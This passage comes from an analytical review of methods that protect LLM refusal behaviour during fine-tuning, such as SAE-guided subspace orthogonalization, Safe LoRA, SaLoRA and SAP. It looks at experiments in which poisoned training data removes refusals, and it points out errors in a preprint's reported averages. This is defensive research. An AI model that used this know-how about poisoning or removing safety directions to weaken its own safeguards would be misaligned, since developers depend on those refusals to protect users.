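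**SAE-guided unlearning**, from a 2025 paper by Xu Wang, Zihao Li and colleagues, also builds subspaces from SAE features, but it aims to make a model forget a subject. During training, it pushes the activations for the unwanted subject into a subspace of features that are irrelevant to that subject, while trying to preserve the model's other knowledge. Subspace orthogonalization instead uses SAE features to mark directions that training must leave alone.

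**Safe LoRA** works on the weights after training has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract a model's weights before chat and safety training from its weights afterwards:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

Safe LoRA treats the directions in $V$ as the safe ones. For each layer, it projects the finished LoRA update onto these directions and measures how similar the result is to the original update. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the update with the projection, which keeps only the part that lies along the safe directions. Subspace orthogonalization does nearly the reverse, because it removes the part of an update that lies in its chosen subspace.

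Safe LoRA needs no harmful prompts and no extra training, only the two sets of weights, which developers of open models often publish. But $V$ contains everything the model learned in becoming a chat model, including safety, following instructions and formatting answers. Performance also depends on settings such as the threshold, and Li, Si and colleagues criticise the method as unstable for this reason. For a good balance of safety and usefulness, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 11% of layers in Llama 2 7B and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method based on the same difference in weights, gradually shrinks the parts of an update that fit the safe directions less well, instead of removing them.

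**SaLoRA**, the method that Li, Si and colleagues propose, builds the protection into the LoRA. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and collect each layer's outputs. The strongest directions in these outputs become the columns of a matrix $U$, and a fixed matrix

$$C = I - UU^{\mathsf{T}}$$

filters everything that training adds to the layer's output. For $U$ = (1, 1)/√2, an added vector of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), as in the gradient example. But $C$ stays in place after training and acts on the output itself, so no optimiser can undo it. Each layer also has its own $U$, computed from its own outputs. For the query matrix this means protecting directions among queries, which avoids the mismatch between attention features and query weights. SaLoRA still can't stop earlier layers from changing a layer's input.

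Li, Si and colleagues report that the filter makes training harder, and they compensate by choosing the starting values of $A$ and $B$ to suit the new task. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the strongest directions in a layer's outputs reflect whatever is common in the text, including grammar and chat format, and not just safety.

Safety-aware probing (SAP), which Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a probe to the gradient computation to identify update directions that would damage safety, so that training can avoid them. Its protection therefore depends on an estimate of harm made during training, while subspace orthogonalization fixes the protected directions in advance.

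Mahmoud and colleagues argue that Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and SAP restrict learning too much because they operate directly on the gradient of a safety subspace, where safety is mixed with other information. Safe LoRA edits finished weights and SaLoRA filters a layer's output, so this description fits them poorly. The point about mixed information is more convincing, because both methods derive their directions from data or weights that contain much besides safety. SAE features could give a narrower target if the SAE has learned refusal features cleanly and the attribution method finds them.

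## Fine-tuning experiments: does the protection work?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested subspace orthogonalization on two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on CommonsenseQA, once with the ordinary dataset and once with a poisoned version that had 10% harmful requests with harmful answers added. They measured accuracy on CommonsenseQA and six other benchmarks, and the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongREJECT. The most informative comparison is with plain LoRA, because the protected method also uses LoRA and differs mainly in removing the refusal component from each update.

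### Ordinary training data

The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses if AdvBench has 520 requests and StrongREJECT has 313. The table shows how many unsafe responses Llama gave:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 (0.77%) | 1 (0.32%) | 45.78% |
| Plain LoRA | 15 (2.88%) | 3 (0.96%) | 80.75% |
| LoRA with protection | 3 (0.58%) | 0 (0%) | 82.72% |

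The protected model learned the task and stayed about as safe as the original. On AdvBench it gave 3 unsafe responses, compared with 15 for the model fine-tuned with plain LoRA. This difference is probably not due to the choice of requests. If each of the 18 unsafe responses were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But plain LoRA did little damage, since the model still responded safely to 505 of the 520 requests. The pattern was the same for Qwen, whose unsafe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 4 to 10 with plain LoRA and to 5 with protection. On AdvBench, Qwen never gave more than 3.

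Plain LoRA raised Llama's CommonsenseQA accuracy by 35 points and led to 13 more unsafe responses out of 833. Steering at the greatest strength raised the TruthfulQA score by about 12 points and the AdvBench ASR to 75%. The LoRA result suggests that a model can become much more accurate on a task without losing many of its refusals. However, CommonsenseQA does not test hallucination, and part of the accuracy gain may come from learning the question format.

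Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise a larger effect, a more than 15-fold reduction in harmful outputs. This figure compares their method with "vanilla" fine-tuning, which presumably updates all of the model's weights and led to 48 unsafe responses on AdvBench. That comparison mixes the effects of the protection and of using LoRA. The reduction on AdvBench is fivefold when the method is compared with plain LoRA.

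### Poisoned training data

Protection made a much bigger difference when the training data included harmful examples:

| Model and method | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain LoRA | 287 (55.19%) | 180 (57.51%) | 80.59% |
| Llama, with protection | 21 (4.04%) | 6 (1.92%) | 81.98% |
| Qwen, plain LoRA | 73 (14.04%) | 94 (30.03%) | 85.42% |
| Qwen, with protection | 0 (0%) | 11 (3.51%) | 84.93% |

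In Llama, protection prevented 266 unsafe responses on AdvBench alone, and accuracy on the training task hardly changed in either model. These results are the best evidence that the method works. They also fit the explanation for why it works, since training on harmful examples makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse, and the projection should remove part of that effect. Some of the effect remained in Llama, which gave 21 unsafe responses on AdvBench after training with protection, compared with 4 before training.

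A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data could use this kind of protection. It wouldn't stop people who have the weights and run the training themselves, because they can leave the projection out.

The poisoned experiment is less relevant to the conflict between truthfulness and safety, because the model loses its refusals by training on data that answers harmful requests, not by becoming more accurate. A method could work very well against such data and still fail to preserve refusals under truthfulness steering. Mahmoud and colleagues did not try steering the model along their hallucination direction after protecting the refusal features.

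### Random features as a control

Any restriction on training might limit how much harm a model can learn. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training but protected 100 randomly chosen SAE features per layer. The table adds their plain LoRA results for comparison:

| Data and protected features | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, StrongREJECT | Qwen, AdvBench | Qwen, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
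| Ordinary, none | 2.88% | 0.96% | 0.58% | 3.19% |
| Ordinary, random | 3.08% | 0.64% | 0.58% | 7.03% |
| Ordinary, refusal | 0.58% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.60% |
| Poisoned, none | 55.19% | 57.51% | 14.04% | 30.03% |
| Poisoned, random | 40.00% | 23.00% | 12.88% | 34.82% |
| Poisoned, refusal | 4.04% | 1.92% | 0.00% | 3.51% |

After fine-tuning on poisoned data, Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench was 40.00% with the random features protected and 4.04% with the refusal features protected, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

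However, protecting random features also had a surprisingly large effect in Llama. It cut unsafe responses on StrongREJECT from 180 to 72, over 60% of the reduction achieved by protecting the refusal features. A hundred random directions should hardly interfere with learning, because they cover such a small part of the activation space. In Qwen, the same treatment raised the number from 94 to 109. Perhaps the ASR after poisoned fine-tuning varies a lot between training runs. The gap between 40.00% and 4.04% seems too large to be explained by such variation, but the reliability of the smaller differences is unknown without repeated runs.

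Random features are also a fairly weak control. Most features in a large SAE dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, while the refusal features contribute strongly to the model's responses. Protecting influential features of any kind might keep the model close to its original behaviour. To test this, researchers could protect features that the same attribution method selects for something unrelated, such as writing formally. They could also protect a few refusal directions found by subtracting average activations. If these worked as well, the SAE would be unnecessary. Luo and colleagues' steering results suggest that such simple directions can match or beat SAE features. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither comparison.

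### Errors in the average scores

In the preprint of January 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues state that their method improves Llama's average accuracy from 56.15% under vanilla fine-tuning to 75.09%, a gain of about 19 points. But the seven scores for vanilla fine-tuning in the same table average 68.73%, so the gain is only about 6 points. The likely cause is the score of 89.0% on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Entering it as 0.89 reproduces the printed average:

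$$\frac{59.21 + 69.02 + 69.57 + 50.26 + 77.54 + 66.54 + 0.89}{7} = 56.15$$

The same mistake affects the average for vanilla fine-tuning of Qwen. The table prints 61.26%, which results from entering 62.00% as 0.62, but the correct average is 70.03%. The table also lists an SST-2 score of 0.91% for safety-aware probing (SAP) on Qwen. This was surely meant to be about 91%, which would raise SAP's average from 59.45% to about 72.3%. SaLoRA's average on Llama should be 54.8% instead of 38.97%.

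All four errors make competing methods look worse than they were. They look like accidents, and they do not affect the attack success rates. They do change the comparison of accuracy, where the protected models come out slightly behind plain LoRA:

| Model and data | Average with plain LoRA | Average with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 76.37% | 75.09% |
| Llama, poisoned | 75.41% | 73.59% |
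| Qwen, ordinary | 76.10% | 73.98% |
| Qwen, poisoned | 76.16% | 74.59% |

These averages include CommonsenseQA, the task the models were trained on. On the other six benchmarks, the protected models average between 1.8 and 2.6 points lower than the plain LoRA ones. The biggest drop is on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where Qwen trained on ordinary data scores 74.24% without protection and 67.59% with it. The protected models average lower in all four comparisons, so protection probably does reduce general ability somewhat. That loss seems acceptable for a model that might otherwise answer half of all harmful requests. It is harder to justify with ordinary data, because there was little damage to prevent.

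### The competing protection methods

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that their method gives the best balance of safety and accuracy, but two of the three rival methods seem to have malfunctioned in their experiments. Llama with SaLoRA scored 19.66% on CommonsenseQA, down from 45.78% before fine-tuning. The questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. Qwen with SaLoRA fell to roughly chance on nearly every benchmark and gave unsafe responses to 52% of AdvBench requests after training on ordinary data. A model this damaged may produce garbled text, which can confuse a safety classifier. The researchers ran the rival methods with default settings, and SaLoRA may have needed different ones.

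*Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* (2025), which introduced SAP, reports that the method reduces harmfulness below the original model's level. In the experiments on Llama, however, fine-tuning with SAP on ordinary data raised the AdvBench ASR from 0.77% to 14.04%, a far larger increase than with plain LoRA. With poisoned data, the ASR was only 2.88%. It is hard to see why adding harmful examples would make a model safer, so these figures may reflect an unstable training run.

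Where SAP did work, its results were close to the new method's. On poisoned data, Llama gave 27 unsafe responses across the two safety tests with either method, although its average accuracy was 9 points lower with SAP. Qwen gave 20 unsafe responses with SAP and 11 with the new method, and its average accuracy was almost identical. Mahmoud and colleagues criticise SAP for failing to preserve accuracy on poisoned data, but this is true only of Llama.

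Safe LoRA kept nearly all the accuracy of plain LoRA but gave weaker protection against poisoned data, with an AdvBench ASR of 40.96% in Llama and 2.31% in Qwen. Safe LoRA is sensitive to its threshold, so the default setting may have been too lenient.

### Did protection also preserve truthfulness?

Mahmoud and colleagues also claim that their method prevents hallucinations from increasing, and support this with TruthfulQA. The table gives Qwen's MC1 scores, along with StrongREJECT ASRs from the same training conditions:

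| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MC1, ordinary data | ASR, ordinary data | MC1, poisoned data | ASR, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 47.5% | 3.51% | 47.6% | 42.17% |
| Plain LoRA | 43.8% | 3.19% | 36.3% | 30.03% |
| LoRA with protection | 49.3% | 1.60% | 50.2% | 3.51% |

Before training, Qwen had an MC1 of 47.3% and an ASR of 1.28%. Llama's MC1 rose from 34.8% before training to 36.5% and 37.8% after protected training on the two datasets.

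The gains over the original models are small. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 35% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{817}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. Llama's gains are 1.7 and 3.0 points. This calculation is too cautious for comparing two models on the same questions, because many answers will be the same for both. What matters is how many questions changed. If $b$ questions became right and $c$ became wrong, the standard error of the difference is about

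$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{817}$$

For example, if 100 questions changed in total, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The smaller gain could then easily be due to chance, while the larger one would be harder to explain that way. Mahmoud and colleagues do not give these counts.

The difference between protection and plain LoRA is much clearer. With poisoned data, Qwen's MC1 is 13.9 points higher with protection. Plain LoRA weakened both truthfulness and refusal, and protecting the refusal features largely preserved both, so the two moved together instead of trading off. The joint decline resembles the emergent misalignment that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o. If harmful examples teach a model to give bad answers in general, preventing that could also improve its TruthfulQA score. Another possibility is that protection simply keeps the model cautious, and that TruthfulQA rewards caution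 because many of its true answers reject a popular claim.

The vanilla fine-tuning results suggest that truthfulness and refusal can also change independently. Fine-tuning on poisoned data this way raised Qwen's ASR on StrongREJECT from 1.28% to 42.17% but barely changed its MC1 score on TruthfulQA. A simple trade-off between the two properties does not explain this result, although a single benchmark can't rule out changes in other kinds of truthfulness.

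### What the experiments did not measure

None of the tests measures unnecessary refusals. A protected model could achieve a low ASR partly by refusing harmless requests more often, as Son and colleagues' model did after they trained it to abstain. XSTest would have shown whether this happened. AdvBench and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain requests, so the results do not show whether protected models resist jailbreaks.

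The evidence on hallucination is even weaker. In every accuracy test, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers and never has to write about a person or an event. The tests also don't measure knowledge refusal. CommonsenseQA always has a correct option and never rewards "I don't know", so training on it may teach a model to answer every question. Such a model could score higher on all seven benchmarks and still make up facts, such as birthdays, more often than before.

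The reported figures also don't show how much results vary across training runs, which matters because several of them look erratic. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge some other limits, including that the method relies on a trained SAE, which may make it impractical at scale.

Measuring the refusal features' strength on harmful prompts before and after training would test the proposed mechanism directly. If the strength stayed constant in the protected models and fell in the others, that would support the mechanism. If it fell in both, the method might be working for another reason.

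### Is there a separate safety subspace?

All subspace methods assume that safety occupies directions that ordinary learning doesn't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such directions. They built candidate subspaces either from the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model, as Safe LoRA does, or from the change in weights after fine-tuning the base model on safe responses only. In both cases, they kept the strongest directions of the change as the columns of a matrix $U$.

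They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, which produced a weight update $\Delta$, and removed the part inside the candidate subspace:

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta - UU^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta$$

Projection reduced harmfulness and maths ability together, whereas if the subspace were specific to safety, most of the maths ability should have remained. In Qwen2.5 3B, the full update raised maths accuracy by 12 points and the harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.52. After projection with half of the directions, the increases were 4 points and 0.22. With a random subspace of the same size, they were 3 points and 0.10, so the supposed safety directions offered no clear advantage.

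Ponkshe and colleagues also did the opposite, keeping only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace. Compared with training along random directions, training along the strongest directions in the subspace improved maths more when the data was maths and made the model more harmful when the data was harmful. They conclude that these are simply directions in which any update has a large effect.

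They also compared updates directly. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases for the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\mathsf{T}}Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 when the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when they are the same or one contains the other. For example, two planes in four dimensions that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. In the comparison with chat training, the largest overlap was between harmful training and maths training. In the comparison with safety-only training, it was between safety training and maths training. The overlap between harmful and safety training was not the largest in either comparison, though one might expect it to be, since harmful training undoes the effects of safety training.

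This last result doesn't rule out that a model has a distinct set of directions for refusal. Safety training might create refusal through those directions, while harmful training might weaken it through changes elsewhere. The protection method couldn't prevent that, because a projection can't block changes outside the subspace it protects.

### Do SAE features escape the objection?

Mahmoud and colleagues choose their directions from activations instead of weights, but this may not avoid the problem. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested activations, taking 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text, and comparing the main directions of the activations with the same overlap measure. The two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths.

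But this test could easily miss a refusal direction, so overlap between the main directions doesn't show that harmful and harmless prompts are inseparable. The main directions in a set of activations are those with the most variation, which may reflect grammar, subject or length. Suppose the activations for harmless prompts lie along a line from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), and those for harmful prompts along a line from (−10, 1) to (10, 1). Both sets vary only in the first coordinate, so their main directions are practically the same, yet the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Smith and colleagues' linear probe recognised harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B almost perfectly, which suggests that real models have such a direction.

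The SAE method looks for features that affect refusals, however much of the variation they explain. The results with poisoned data suggest that this works to some extent. Protection greatly reduced harmful compliance, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed about the same. Ponkshe and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety improved only with a proportional loss in task performance.

Part of the difference may come from timing. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update, which can destroy something the model relies on. Mahmoud and colleagues removed them at every training step, so the model could learn the task in another way. The tasks also differ, and multi-step maths may need more of the model's general abilities than choosing among five short answers. A fair test would apply both kinds of subspace during training to the same model and data.

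The objection still partly holds, because the losses of around 2 points on the six untrained benchmarks suggest that the protected directions overlap somewhat with general abilities.

Cai, Wen and colleagues argue in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* that the degree of conflict also varies substantially between attention heads, so applying one rule to all parameters can give a poor balance. Ponkshe and colleagues still found no separation when they repeated their weight tests layer by layer, but each layer contains many heads, so differences between heads could have averaged out.

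### Related experiments: SAGE, SafeGrad and SAILS

Safety-Aware Gated Editing (SAGE) comes closest to an independent test of the general idea. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* describes it as a two-stage method. The first stage estimates a refusal subspace in the activations. The second learns small edits to the activations that improve performance on a task, and keeps every edit at right angles to that subspace. Some edits add a vector and others rescale the activation, and learned gates control when they apply.

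A companion paper, *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*, adds that the model's weights stay frozen and that the edits operate while the model runs. The constraint therefore applies to the edits themselves, so AdamW can't undo it. However, an edit in one layer can still weaken refusal in later layers.

The researchers adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ARC's science questions and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. SAGE consistently had lower ASRs than standard methods on StrongREJECT, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with competitive accuracy. It also had lower ASRs than activation editing without the constraint, a comparison that isolates the constraint's effect more cleanly than one with LoRA. The result supports keeping updates away from refusal directions, but it does not test using an SAE to choose features. As measures of hallucination, ARC and BoolQ have the same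 limits as CommonsenseQA.

*SafeGrad* (2025) removes the harmful component of each task update. It defines safety by how closely the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities match the original model's across the whole response, not just in a few refusal words. This definition uses outputs, so the method doesn't need to select internal features or find a complete list of those involved in refusal. But the original model's outputs include its mistakes, so matching them too closely could preserve unnecessary refusals as well as justified ones.

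SAILS (Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace) uses SAE features for nearly the opposite purpose. Instead of keeping training out of the safety directions, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, start training inside them, in order to teach a model to refuse:

1. They run safe and unsafe responses through the model and select the SAE features whose average strength differs most between the two groups.
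2. They combine the directions of these features into a smaller set at right angles to one another.
3. They use this set as the starting value of the LoRA matrix $B$, which determines where the update can write.
4. They train on 11,532 conversations in which a model had responded safely to attempts to provoke it, mixed with some ordinary instructions.

The best result was a safety rate of 99.6% in Gemma 2 9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning, although SAILS trained only 0.19% as many parameters. This suggests that SAE features can give useful directions for learning to refuse. It doesn't show that they would preserve existing refusals, because training can move the LoRA out of the safety subspace after the first step. A model that refuses too much could also score as well as a careful one on the safety benchmarks, which don't test truthfulness.

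Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that SAEs find safety subspaces better than simpler methods. They measure the error of an estimated subspace by the difference between its projection matrix and the true one:

$$E = \lVert P_{\text{estimated}} - P_{\text{true}} \rVert_F$$

The simpler method, subtracting averages, gives a single direction. If the true subspace has $r$ dimensions and contains this direction, the estimate misses the other $r - 1$ dimensions and the error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$, which is 2 when $r = 5$. The SAE method can select many features, so its error can be much smaller.

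The result is correct under its assumptions, but the comparison is uneven because one direction can never span five dimensions. Subtracting averages separately for different kinds of harm, as Joad and colleagues did for different kinds of refusal, gives several directions without an SAE. The proof assumes that each safety concept has its own SAE feature that points in almost the right direction, and that concepts unrelated to safety have the same average strength in both groups. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the features in artificial data, so the first assumption may be far from true in practice.
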